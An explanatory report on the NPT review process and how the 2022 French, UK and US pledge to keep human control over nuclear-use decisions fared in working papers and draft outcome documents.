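# Human control of nuclear weapons in NPT review papers and draft outcomes, 2022 to 2026

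## How does the NPT review process work, and what does "human in the loop" mean?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement on limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. It has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, who meet about every five years to review how it is working. The treaty does not mention computers or artificial intelligence (AI), but since 2022 governments have used its review meetings to discuss whether people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons as militaries adopt more software. France, the United Kingdom and the United States pledged to keep such control in July 2022. The first draft of the 2026 outcome included a sentence on human control, but the last draft did not. The significance of such statements depends on which document they appear in and on what "control" or a human "in the loop" means in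 that document.

### The treaty's bargain

The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All other parties are non-nuclear-weapon states. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined, so agreements in the review process do not commit them.

The treaty's text, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) reproduces in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, sets out the parties' obligations. Under Articles I and II, the nuclear-weapon states undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and the other states undertake not to receive or make them. Non-nuclear-weapon states also accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency that civil nuclear material stays in civil use (Article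 III). All parties keep a right to peaceful nuclear energy (Article IV). "Control" in Articles I and II refers to which state commands the weapons, not to how that state divides the work between people and machines.

In return, Article VI obliges each party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline. Many parties point to a 1996 advisory opinion in which the International Court of Justice found a duty to conclude these negotiations as well as pursue them. The United Nations' *Chair's summary* (2024) of that year's preparatory meeting includes this view. Much of the disagreement in the review process is about whether the five have done enough under this article.

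Keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons is a form of what diplomats call risk reduction, which covers measures meant to make nuclear use less likely, whatever the number of weapons. It is not disarmament in the Article VI sense because it removes no warheads. According to the same summary, many parties hold that risk reduction complements disarmament but cannot substitute for it. If a nuclear-weapon state offers a promise about human control, other delegations may therefore approve of the promise or suspect the motive, and sometimes the same delegation may do both.

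### One review cycle

Article VIII(3) of the NPT required only one review conference, five years after the treaty took effect. Later ones needed a request from a majority of the parties. In 1995 the parties adopted the current schedule of a Review Conference every five years, with a Preparatory Committee session in each of the three years before it (see VCDNP 2023). The preparatory sessions last two weeks each and take place in Vienna, Geneva and New York. Those for the 2026 conference took place in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

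These sessions settle practical matters such as dates, officers and the draft agenda. The first two are also supposed to pass a factual summary to the next session, and the third is supposed to make "every effort" to agree on recommendations for the conference. According to VCDNP, as of 2023 the parties had never agreed on substantive recommendations, and no session had adopted a factual summary since 2002. The Arms Control Association's *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* reports that the 2025 session also produced no agreed recommendations.

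The Review Conference lasts four weeks in New York. It opens with several days of general debate, in which ministers and ambassadors set out their governments' positions. Three main committees then divide the subject matter. The 2026 allocation gave Article VI and security assurances (promises not to use nuclear weapons against states without them) to Main Committee I, safeguards and nuclear-weapon-free zones to Main Committee II, and peaceful uses to Main Committee III. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints this allocation. Language on who or what controls a nuclear launch normally falls to Main Committee I or the smaller subsidiary body that works alongside it.

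Committee chairs circulate drafts based on the debate and on the papers that parties have submitted. If a committee cannot agree, its chair usually forwards the draft to the conference president anyway, and the president merges the three committees' drafts into a single draft final document. Parties spend the last week revising it, partly in full session and partly in small groups of 15 to 25 states that the president picks. The 2022 timetable was very tight. According to Wan, in *The 10th review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the three chairs' papers and the president's first draft were all dated 22 August, the second revision followed on 25 August, and the conference closed on the 26th. Observers from outside government cannot attend the subsidiary bodies, and the small groups meet in private, so it is hard to establish afterwards who objected to a particular phrase.

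The parties adopt decisions by consensus, although the rules allow a vote. Under Rule 28, the president must first defer any vote on a matter of substance for 48 hours and keep looking for agreement. A decision can then pass with a two-thirds majority of those voting, provided that majority includes at least half plus one of the states taking part. Negotiations usually run to the final hours, so the delay alone makes a vote impractical. VCDNP adds that the parties fear a vote would weaken whatever they adopted, and that they had not voted even on procedural questions, which need only a simple majority. Verma (2026) observes in *NPT Review Conference 2026* that every state therefore in effect holds a veto.

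Consensus does not require anyone to speak in favour, because silence counts as assent. In a typical example from the United Nations record of a 2025 preparatory meeting, the chair said he took it that the committee wished to adopt a draft decision on the conference's dates, and the next line reads "It was so decided." If a state objects to a clause in the draft final document, the president will probably cut or soften it. But the parties adopt the document as a whole, so a clause can also fail because a state objects to something else in the text. The failure of a document is therefore not, on its own, evidence that anyone opposed a given sentence in it.

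The last three Review Conferences, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, adopted no substantive outcome. In 2026 the president did not put the final draft forward for adoption, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The most recent success, in 2010, was partial. The parties adopted an action plan by consensus, but the president issued the review of past conduct on his own authority. The next conference is due in 2031.

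### What each kind of document is worth

The review process produces many documents, and people who quote them do not always say which type they are quoting. The table ranks the main types by how close each comes to a commitment that all parties share.

| Document | Who stands behind it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The delegation or group that delivers it | A position on the day |
| Working paper | The party or parties that submit it | A considered written position; commits nobody else |
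| National report | The reporting state | That state's own account of how it carries out the treaty |
| Chair's summary | The chair alone | One person's reading of the debate |
| Draft final document | The conference president | A judgement of what might win consensus; no shared standing unless adopted |
| Adopted final document | All parties, by consensus | A shared political commitment that later conferences review |

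This order is a poor guide to how much a document reveals about nuclear policy. A national report from a nuclear-weapon state is better evidence of that state's intentions than a chair's summary, although the summary covers far more governments. The 2024 summary opens with a warning that it "is not agreed language". The chair uses a few phrases to show roughly how much support a view had, without giving names or numbers: "States parties", "many States parties", "some States parties" and "one State party". For example, the paragraph on modernising nuclear arsenals reports that "many" were concerned about it and one defended it.

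In 2023 the chair accepted that his summary would not win consensus and planned to file it as a working paper in his own name. Iran, backed by Russia and Syria, objected to listing it at all, and the chair withdrew it so that the meeting could adopt its procedural report, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 18, No. 6*.

An adopted final document does not amend the treaty. Amendment requires approval by a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states, followed by ratification. But adopted outcomes last, and in 2024 the parties were still invoking the decisions of 1995, the final document of 2000 and the action plan of 2010 as valid commitments. A conference can also produce lasting decisions without a full final document. *The 2020 NPT Review Conference* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, notes that in 1995 the parties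 failed to agree a comprehensive text but still adopted a package of decisions, including the treaty's indefinite extension. No conference since 2010 has produced anything comparable. Therefore, nothing that governments have put into NPT papers about human control from 2022 onwards has reached the last and strongest category in the table, the adopted final document.

The year in a document symbol is the planned year of the review conference, which is often not the year the document was written. The 2022 pledge is in NPT/CONF.2020/WP.70, the seventieth working paper of the conference planned for 2020. The Covid-19 pandemic delayed that conference four times, and it met from 1 to 26 August 2022 under its old number. Preparatory papers carry the year of the conference they prepare for, so a French working paper of August 2023 is NPT/CONF.2026/PC.I/WP.37, where "PC.I" is the first preparatory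 session. "MC.I" stands for Main Committee I, "CRP" marks a conference room paper, the usual form for a president's draft, and "Rev." marks a revision. Some working papers are not written by governments, such as the 2024 chair's summary, NPT/CONF.2026/PC.II/WP.44.

### Nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send orders. States keep the details secret and their arrangements differ, but the work follows a rough sequence. Satellites and radars pick up a possible launch. Officers assess whether the warning is real and what is under attack. Planners and advisers prepare options. A political leader, or a small group, decides. The order then passes through a communications network to crews, who check that it is authentic and carry it out, and a later order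 may be needed to stop. Software can assist at every stage, for instance by filtering sensor data, estimating where a missile will land, comparing options or rerouting messages around damaged links. It could in principle also replace people by declaring a warning genuine, choosing the response, issuing the order or firing the weapon. The line between assisting and replacing people is not always clear, since a leader with minutes to decide may have little information beyond what the software has selected and displayed.

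Alvira (2025), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, expects little open discussion of these systems in formal NPT meetings because the nuclear-weapon states regard them as a national security matter. Diplomats have instead relied on short, general phrases, the best known being "human in the loop".

### In, on and out of the loop

A human is *in the loop* when a system cannot take a given action until a person decides that it should. A human is *on the loop* when the system can act without that decision but a person is watching and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* when the system acts with no human input. With a human in the loop, a nuclear launch order would not be sent until someone authorised it; with a human on the loop, it would be sent unless someone intervened in time; and with humans out of the loop, nobody would be able to intervene.

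The usual source for these distinctions is the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which applies to weapons in general and never mentions nuclear arms. Its glossary has three relevant categories. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only targets that a human operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. A human-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system that lets an operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

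The directive does not contain the phrase "in the loop". Two days before it came out, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published a report that used the three loop labels. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) then matched the labels to the department's categories: "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to human-supervised weapons, and "out of the loop" to autonomous weapons. It also warned that a weapon with a nominal supervisor can effectively be an out-of-the-loop weapon if the supervision is limited enough.

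Later writers have tended to merge the two vocabularies. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) attributes to the Pentagon a 2012 definition under which a weapon must "require human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". This definition is close to the semi-autonomous category, but the quoted words are not in the directive. A more serious misreading is that US policy requires a human in the loop for all weapons. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes an army colonel who believed this in 2021 and corrects him. The 2012 standard requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials can approve weapons outside the default categories.

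The borrowed definition fits nuclear weapons poorly. It depends on who chooses the target, and it leaves much to the machine once a person has chosen. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank targets, and even determine "timing of when to fire". The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles, which no one steers after launch. In a nuclear crisis, the more pressing worry is often the earlier judgment about whether an attack is under way. A state could keep a person in the loop for the launch order while software alone assessed the warning that prompted it. So "human in the loop" means little unless its user specifies which action the person must approve.

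The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. No equivalent text exists for nuclear operations. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or guidelines for using AI in them, and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the human-in-the-loop principle into practice.

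## What did France, the United Kingdom and the United States pledge in 2022?

The pledge is one sentence in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a three-page working paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted to the 2022 Review Conference. The paper, numbered WP.70, is dated 29 July 2022, three days before the conference opened.

The three governments wrote in paragraph 5 (vii) that, "[c]onsistent with long-standing policy", they would "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". "Employment" officially means use. The paper never mentions artificial intelligence, autonomy or automation, although the Arms Control Association and others now cite the sentence in discussions of AI.

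### The pledge's place in the paper

WP.70 has eight paragraphs. In paragraph 1, the three governments reaffirm the 3 January 2022 statement by the leaders of all five nuclear-weapon states, including its line that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also condemn Russia's war against Ukraine and its "reckless nuclear actions". Paragraph 2 covers disarmament and arms control, including nuclear testing and the production of material for weapons. Paragraphs 3 to 5 cover risk reduction, and the human-control sentence is the seventh of nine items there. The last three paragraphs cover civil nuclear energy, the International Atomic Energy Agency, and cooperation with other states and civil society.

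Quoting the pledge alone leaves out the opening of paragraph 5, where the three governments offer to work with others on "elements of risk reduction that the Review Conference could endorse". The nine items follow as examples. The governments were therefore describing their own conduct and also proposing language that all the NPT's parties might adopt.

The list would have needed rewriting for use in a conference text, because every item is in the first person. "We will maintain human control" commits three states. A conference text would have had to refer to "the nuclear-weapon States", which would have included China and Russia, and neither had signed the paper. In 5 (vii), the three governments also did not ask anyone else to make the same promise, though elsewhere they encouraged other states to match their transparency on nuclear policy and called on "all relevant states" to declare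 a moratorium on nuclear tests.

The sentence in 5 (vii) is firmer than most of the other items, which describe aims or current practice with verbs such as "seek", "continue" and "maintain". Only 5 (vii) and 5 (iv), which is about not targeting other states' territory, use "will" about the three governments' own future behaviour.

### The wording, phrase by phrase

The phrase "consistent with long-standing policy" presents the pledge as existing practice, so none of the three states had to announce a change. It may also limit the pledge. If a government's policy already allowed some automated function, the pledge does not clearly rule it out, and the paper cites no earlier document showing what the policy was. The public record contained little either. The Arms Control Association notes that a US commission on AI recommended in 2021 that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize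 employment of nuclear weapons", so the commission evidently thought a clear public statement was still missing.

The pledge to maintain "human control and involvement" sets two standards. Control normally means the power to determine what happens. Someone can be involved without that power, for example by passing on what a screen displays. Because the pledge requires both, involvement alone does not satisfy it. But the paper defines neither term, and the "human" could be a president, a general or a junior operator. The three governments also did not use the phrase "in the loop", so they did not expressly promise that a system would wait for a person's decision before acting.

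The word "all" in "all actions critical to" rules out exceptions, such as one for a crisis in which communications have failed. "Critical" limits the promise to some actions. The paper has no list of critical actions or method for identifying them, so each government can decide for itself whether, say, merging data from several warning satellites is critical. The pledge also covers actions rather than systems, so the three countries can put software anywhere in nuclear command and control, provided that people keep control of the critical steps.

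The pledge's scope comes mostly from the words "informing and executing". "Executing" covers the steps from sending the order to launching the weapon, and "informing" covers the warning, assessment and planning that come before a decision. A promise that only a person may order a launch would leave out those earlier steps. They matter because, as one submission to a UK parliamentary committee explains, people who control the use of nuclear weapons still need sound information.

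Read literally, the pledge covers what leads up to a decision and what follows it, but not the decision itself. It would be perverse to conclude that a machine may decide, since human control over everything before and after would then serve little purpose. WP.70 does not plainly state that only people decide on nuclear use, probably because the three governments thought this too obvious to write down.

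"Sovereign decisions" means that each state decides alone. No ally or international body gains a right to approve the decision or inspect how a government reaches it. Because the phrase names no office, three countries with different chains of command could use the same sentence. It suits France particularly well. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 4th meeting* (2022) reports that the French delegate told Main Committee I on 12 August that the nuclear-weapon states were not homogeneous, and that a common treaty on security assurances could work only if they harmonised their doctrines.

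Finally, "concerning nuclear weapons employment" limits the pledge to the use of nuclear weapons. Maintenance, deployment and alert levels fall outside it unless they become critical to a decision about use. Conventional strikes also fall outside it, even those aimed at another country's nuclear forces. But "concerning" is fairly broad, and can cover a decision to hold back or call off an attack as well as a decision to launch one.

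Because the promise does not mention AI, it applies to any technology, from a simple automatic trigger to a large AI model, and will not go out of date. But the three governments also offered no guidance on the questions AI raises, such as how to test a model that sorts warning data or how much an officer should rely on its output.

### Time to decide and control of the weapons

In the neighbouring item 5 (v), the three governments describe procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". Real control requires time, because a rushed leader has little chance to question a computer's recommendation. The item sets no minimum, so each government judges what is "sufficient". It does specify that the time is for "leaders", a more specific term than "human" in 5 (vii).

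In 5 (vi) the three governments state that they keep their weapons "safe, secure and under persistent positive control" to prevent accidents and unauthorised detonations. "Control" here has a different meaning, custody of the weapons, which a state secures with guards, codes, locks and laws. Some of those measures can work automatically, and a lock may be safer if it needs no operator. A state could therefore fully meet 5 (vi) and still let software dominate the assessment of an attack, a possibility that only 5 (vii) addresses.

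### Where the wording came from

The three governments presented their principles as a way to carry out the five leaders' statement of January 2022. That statement had no clause on human control, but it provided the language of responsibility. *The Nuclear Responsibilities Primer* (Spilman, Cervasio and colleagues, 2024) points out that the five leaders described avoiding war between their states and reducing strategic risks as "our foremost responsibilities".

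Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers submitted to the 2022 NPT Review Conference* lists a joint paper on strategic risk reduction (WP.33) and a shared glossary of nuclear terms (WP.51) from all five nuclear-weapon states. Only France, the United Kingdom and the United States sponsored WP.70. Russia, which had invaded Ukraine that February, was very unlikely to co-sign a paper that condemned it in the first paragraph, but this does not explain China's absence.

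Britain was the first of the three to publish a promise of human control in 2022. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* came out on 15 June, about six weeks before WP.70. In a passage quoted by the Arms Control Association, the ministry promised that, whatever use it made of AI in strategic systems, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". It also strongly encouraged other nuclear states to make similar commitments. The promise does not ban AI from strategic systems, but it is the clearest evidence that at least one sponsor of WP.70 had AI in mind.

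The phrasing of 5 (vii) is much closer to the US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, which sets out the country's nuclear policy. The department promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions to "initiate and terminate" the use of nuclear weapons. The review also refers to giving the President "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action", which is almost exactly the wording of 5 (v). Similarly, WP.70 states that any use of nuclear weapons would "fundamentally change" the nature of a conflict, while the review states that any *adversary* use would "fundamentally alter" it.

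The Federation of American Scientists' *The Biden Administration’s Nuclear Posture Review* reports that the administration sent Congress a classified version of the review in March 2022. The US delegate told the Review Conference on 4 August that the review was complete. The public version appeared on 27 October, after WP.70, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). American officials most likely brought language from their finished review into the joint paper. The March text remains classified, so it is also possible that they added some of the wording to the public version afterwards.

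| | UK strategy, June 2022 | WP.70, July 2022 | US review, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Human political control" | "Human control and involvement" | A human "in the loop" |
| What people must control | The weapons | Critical actions that inform and execute decisions | Critical actions that inform and execute decisions |
| Who decides | Political authorities, by implication | Each state; no office named | The President |
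| Which decisions | Not specified | Those "concerning" nuclear use | Those to start and to end nuclear use |
| Names AI | Yes | No | Not in this passage |

The American version is more exact than WP.70. It names the decision-maker, which the phrase "sovereign decisions" does not. It also begins with "In all cases", directly after the department explains that the United States can launch its forces while an attack is under way but does not rely on doing so. The pledge therefore covers the situation in which the pressure to automate would be greatest.

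"Initiate and terminate" splits nuclear use into two decisions and requires a human in the loop for both. A state that fears an enemy might forge a recall order has a reason to want a person involved in stopping, even though an automatic stop seems less dangerous than an automatic launch. The word "concerning" in WP.70 probably covers both decisions without naming either.

The US text is weaker in one way, because a human "in the loop" need only be present at a step and approve it, while "control" suggests that the person understands what is happening and can change it. Neither government document explains its term, so how much this difference matters depends on how officials interpret the words.

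### How other governments responded

WP.70 attracted little direct comment. More than 20 delegations spoke when Main Committee I first met, on 4 August, but none named the paper, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 1st meeting* (2022). Two of its sponsors, France and the United States, spoke about risk reduction without mentioning human control. France listed several kinds of risk reduction, including crisis communication and openness about doctrine, and the United States discussed the subject at length. Cuba came closest to the subject of human control when it cited the automation of conventional weapons, and their growing links with nuclear systems, as examples of failure to comply with the NPT.

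Timing may be part of the reason. The three governments submitted the paper on the last working day before the conference, and the secretariat at first circulated it without the official translations. Delegations that favoured risk reduction could also support the "nuclear risk reduction package" (WP.9) from the Stockholm Initiative, a group of non-nuclear-weapon states. Belgium, Finland and Switzerland all recommended proposals from the Initiative.

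The debate on 4 August shows what many non-nuclear-weapon states thought of such offers. Egypt spoke for the New Agenda Coalition, which campaigns for faster disarmament and also includes Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. The coalition supported urgent proposals to reduce nuclear risk but warned that, without a direct link to disarmament, they "at best sustained the illusion" that people could live with nuclear weapons indefinitely. Ireland wanted benchmarks for risk-reduction measures, and South Africa wanted more from the nuclear-weapon states than political signals and talks among themselves. Mexico would accept such measures in the final document as long as nobody treated them as a substitute for disarmament.

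France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already answered this objection in paragraph 4 of their paper. They accepted that risk reduction "does not replace disarmament obligations" and described it as a "complementary and necessary step". This appears to meet Mexico's condition, but not the coalition's demand for a direct link, because the disarmament measures in paragraph 2 have no dates and are not tied to the risk-reduction list. None of the objecting delegations opposed human control itself. They were concerned that the nuclear-weapon states would take credit for modest steps and postpone disarmament.

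### The quarrel over "responsible"

The paper's title, which called the three governments' practices "responsible", was more provocative than its seventh item. The governments also called themselves "responsible custodians of nuclear weapons" and, in the same paragraph, called Russia's nuclear rhetoric "irresponsible". France made a similar distinction at the conference. According to United Nations press coverage, its representative described Russia's strategy in Ukraine as intimidation and added that "this is not what France calls deterrence".

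Critics rejected the distinction. The Palestinian delegate told Main Committee I that it was not the conference's job to assess whether nuclear-weapon states were acting responsibly, because the mere existence of the weapons was irresponsible. Acheson (2022), in *Ending la doctrina de la muerte*, an editorial for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, cited Austria's point that every nuclear deterrence policy depends on a threat to use the weapons. On this view, a state cannot call itself responsible because it makes its threats calmly, since a calm threat differs from a reckless one only in tone.

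The argument continued after the conference. Spilman and colleagues at the London think tank BASIC report that in 2023 Brazil called responsible possession of nuclear weapons an oxymoron and objected to a "monopoly of responsibility". The New Agenda Coalition said there was no such thing as "responsible nuclear deterrence". BASIC had advised British officials to stop using the phrase "responsible nuclear weapon state" because it was polarising.

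Spilman and colleagues separate claims about a state's identity ("we are a responsible state") from claims about its conduct ("we do this in a responsible manner"). WP.70 contains both. Its title refers to practices, which a critic of nuclear weapons could judge one at a time. Its phrase "responsible custodians" is a claim about identity, which anyone who thinks no state should have these weapons will find hard to accept.

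There is a good case that the paper was self-serving, because its sponsors chose the standards, reported that they already met nearly all of them, and named a rival that did not. BASIC's *Nuclear Responsibilities and the NPT* (2025) finds that parties in the review process frequently claim to be responsible to justify their own behaviour while criticising that of others. But if people do stay in control of nuclear decisions, everyone is safer, whatever the three governments hoped to gain by promising it. The paper's title mattered more than the sponsors' motives for the prospects of agreement, since some delegations might have felt that endorsing any item on the list also meant accepting the states that hold the weapons.

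Replying to US criticism on 4 August, China's delegate called his country's nuclear strategy "highly responsible" and pointed to its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which the United States has not matched. He also complained that Washington wanted arms control talks to install a "crisis control guardrail" while it continued to provoke China. Given this view of American motives, China was unlikely to welcome an American-backed list of good practices.

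Russia's reaction is harder to document. The PIR Center's *Review of the 1st week of X NPT Review Conference* (2022), from a Russian research institute, describes Russian and Chinese attacks on the NPT compliance of the Western "nuclear troika" but does not mention WP.70. Russia had an obvious reason to reject the whole paper because of what paragraph 1 said about Russia. Neither the PIR Center's review nor the record of 4 August shows Russia or China opposing human control itself.

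### Why the pledge is political and not legally binding

As a working paper, WP.70 creates no treaty obligations. A government can sometimes bind itself legally through a public declaration if it shows that it intends to. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had done this when it announced an end to its atmospheric nuclear tests. WP.70 shows no such intention. Its title refers to "principles" and "practices", and the three governments offered the list for endorsement by a conference whose outcomes are political rather than legally binding.

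Two weeks later, at the meeting of 12 August, France's delegate insisted that the security assurances France had given unilaterally to other NPT parties "were already legally binding". France made no such claim for 5 (vii), which was also a unilateral promise.

According to the United Nations record, Malaysia argued at the same meeting that unilateral declarations on security assurances were inadequate because governments could withdraw or change them relatively easily. The human-control pledge has the same weakness, since a new administration in any of the three countries could drop it without notifying anyone. The paper also provides for no inspections or reports, so other states would struggle to show that a government had broken the pledge, particularly when that government decides which actions are "critical".

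A political promise still has some force, because the three governments presented it in writing to all the other parties, who can quote it back to them and compare it with later national reports. An endorsement by the Review Conference would have added to that force and could have extended the promise to China and Russia. But the conference adopted no final document, so the pledge remained a commitment by its three sponsors only. The document failed because Russia alone opposed the compromise text on the occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks NPT Conference Consensus Over Ukraine*.

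## Did the 2022 draft final document include human control?

The last draft of the 2022 final document contains no wording on human control. The draft, the United Nations' *Working paper of the President on the Final Document* (2022), is numbered WP.77 and dated 26 August, the day the conference ended. It includes nothing from the pledge that France, the United Kingdom and the United States had made four weeks earlier, and it never mentions artificial intelligence. It refers once to emerging technologies, the collective term in NPT papers for AI, cyber capabilities, new space systems and similar developments. In paragraph 187.37(a), the nuclear-weapon states would have promised more dialogue on the "potential implications" of these technologies.

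None of the 187 numbered paragraphs in WP.77 deals with the division of work between people and machines in nuclear command. The first 186 mostly review how the parties have carried out the treaty, and the last lists 102 points for the years ahead. The word "control" appears often, but it refers to control over weapons that a state must not transfer (paragraphs 4 and 5), export controls (55 to 57), and Ukraine's control of its own nuclear sites (34 and 187.50). The two mentions of cybersecurity (43 and 187.63) are about protecting nuclear material and facilities.

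### From the committee drafts to the president's text

According to *First drafts of NPT Review Conference outcome documents are released* (2022) by ICAN, a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, Main Committee I reviewed past conduct while Subsidiary Body 1 drafted future actions, and both circulated their first drafts on 12 August. A promise to keep humans in control would have fitted better among the 29 actions in the subsidiary body's draft than in the committee's review. ICAN listed what was new and what was missing in both drafts and did not mention human control or AI. But ICAN was mainly looking for disarmament commitments and might not have mentioned a minor clause on command systems.

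Main Committee I revised its text four days later. The revision, the United Nations' *Draft Report of Main Committee 1 of the 10th NPT Review Conference* (2022), has 51 paragraphs and contains nothing on human control or emerging technologies. It covers risk reduction in general terms. Paragraph 15 is about lowering alert levels, and paragraph 17 about reducing the risk of nuclear use by intention, miscalculation or accident. Paragraph 18 describes risk reduction as an interim measure that "does not legitimize the continued existence of nuclear weapons".

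The chairs merged the two disarmament drafts on 19 August. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 NPT Review Conference* lists a first draft final document on 22 August and two revisions on 25 August. The Swedish research institute SIPRI reports that the conference president, Gustavo Zlauvinen, asked Finland's ambassador, Jarmo Viinanen, to lead a smaller group of states in talks that covered the disarmament sections.

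The text became weaker in several places as it was revised. In paragraph 22 of the 16 August revision, the conference "welcomes" the five leaders' affirmation that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. In paragraph 121 of WP.77, the conference only "notes" their joint statement, and the sentence about nuclear war is gone. The phrase about not legitimising nuclear weapons is also gone, and in its place paragraph 187.36 describes risk reduction as "neither a substitute nor a prerequisite for nuclear disarmament".

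Other clauses appeared in drafts and were later removed. RECNA's *NPT Blog 2022 Final Edition No.1* (2022), from a research centre at Nagasaki University, tracks a call for nuclear-weapon states to adopt no-first-use policies, under which they would promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The call appeared in the drafts of 12, 19 and 22 August, and negotiators deleted it on 25 August. The texts of 16 and 26 August show that neither the committee's revised review nor the text that the president kept contained a human-control clause, but negotiators could in principle have added and deleted one between those dates.

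### What the nuclear-weapon states would have promised on technology

Paragraph 187.37 contains the draft's main promises on risk reduction. In 187.37(a), the nuclear-weapon states commit "to intensify regular dialogue" among themselves and with non-nuclear-weapon states. The dialogue would cover nuclear doctrines and arsenals, the root causes of international tension, and the implications of emerging technologies.

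A state could have kept this promise to talk without changing any system or disclosing how much of its warning network ran on software. The draft does not specify which technologies count as emerging, or what their implications are for. The phrase most naturally refers to implications for nuclear risk, because the opening of 187.37 concerns miscalculation, misperception, miscommunication and accident. The same opening makes the commitments "without prejudice to national security", which would have given governments a reason to keep their command systems out of the discussion. Paragraph 187.38 called on the five to report on these commitments at later meetings, so other parties could at least have asked what the dialogue had covered.

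WP.77 had counterparts to two other items in the pledge paper, on not targeting other states and on time for leaders to decide. In 187.37(c), the five nuclear-weapon states would have committed to maintain their practice of not targeting "each other or any other state" and to develop procedures "to increase the time available for decision-making". These passages may not have come from the pledge paper, since the five leaders had already made a very similar statement on targeting in January 2022. The draft included these commitments but none on human control.

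More time for decisions would have helped human control indirectly, but the clause did not require anyone to use that time to check warnings. A government could also have gained time by letting software process warnings faster, with less human checking.

Williams (2024), in *The nuclear order and emerging technologies*, counted 27 uses of "technology" in the draft final document, only one of them about how emerging technologies affect nuclear risk or disarmament. WP.77 supports the general point, since it mentions technology mostly in passages on peaceful uses, such as energy and technical cooperation, and emerging technologies only in 187.37(a).

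However, Williams quotes a sentence from the draft that is not in WP.77, the document she cites. In her version, the nuclear-weapon states undertake to "better understand and minimize vulnerabilities" related to disruptive technologies and cyber capacities, and "to refrain from any actions" involving these technologies that could increase nuclear risks. The sentence probably comes from an earlier draft. If so, negotiators reduced a promise of restraint to a promise of dialogue, which was a substantial loss. Although the sentence did not mention human control, other states could have cited it to object to, for example, a system that launched automatically on warning.

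### Where the technology language came from

The closest match among the proposals is the Stockholm Initiative's *A nuclear risk reduction package* (2022), working paper WP.9/Rev.1. The revised version of 12 August lists 31 supporting states, including Germany, Japan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Sweden. They wanted the conference to adopt political declarations, commitments by the nuclear-weapon states and others, and a follow-up process.

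The package mentions artificial intelligence (AI) twice. Paragraph 8(d)(iii) encourages the five nuclear-weapon states to work on steps to stop new technologies from creating nuclear risks or making existing ones worse. It lists cyber, AI and machine learning, and adds that some technologies might reduce risks. Paragraph 10(b)(iii) encourages research and dialogue on "the implications of emerging technologies on nuclear risks", again including AI.

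There is good evidence that the final document's drafters used this package. Its paragraphs 9(a) and 9(c), on confidence-building and on dialogue to ease tensions, reappear almost word for word as 187.39(a) and (b) of WP.77. The origin of 187.37(a) is less certain, because "implications of emerging technologies" is a common phrase in diplomatic writing and could have come from elsewhere. But 187.37(a) seems to combine the expanded dialogue in paragraph 8 with the research topic in paragraph 10. It leaves out the references to AI and to nuclear risks, and the request for steps to reduce the danger.

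A separate group of 17 states, including Austria, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, addressed automation more directly in their working paper, *Measures to reduce the breadth of risks associated with nuclear weapons* (United Nations, 2022, WP.60/Rev.1). They argued in paragraph 1 that automation had "further heightened the potential for error and fast-tracked escalation". In paragraph 15 they listed the growing automation of weapon systems and the exposure of command and early-warning systems to cyberattack as causes of nuclear risk. They also pointed out that nuclear secrecy makes such risks hard to assess.

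These states did not ask for human control either. They wanted the final document to call for fewer weapons, lower alert levels, an end to launch-on-warning policies, more openness, and protection of command systems from cyberthreats (paragraph 19(l)). Much of this list came from a 2016 report by a UN working group. However, WP.77 mentions neither automation nor cyberthreats to command systems.

The table gives the paragraphs in which each document raises these subjects.

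| Document | Human control | AI | Automation | New or emerging technologies | Time to react or decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm package, WP.9/Rev.1 | None | 8(d)(iii), 10(b)(iii) | None | 2, 8(d)(iii), 10(b)(iii) | None |
| Paper by 17 states, WP.60/Rev.1 | None | None | 1, 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Main Committee I revision, 16 August | None | None | None | None | None |
| President's text, WP.77 | None | None | None | 187.37(a) | 187.37(c) |

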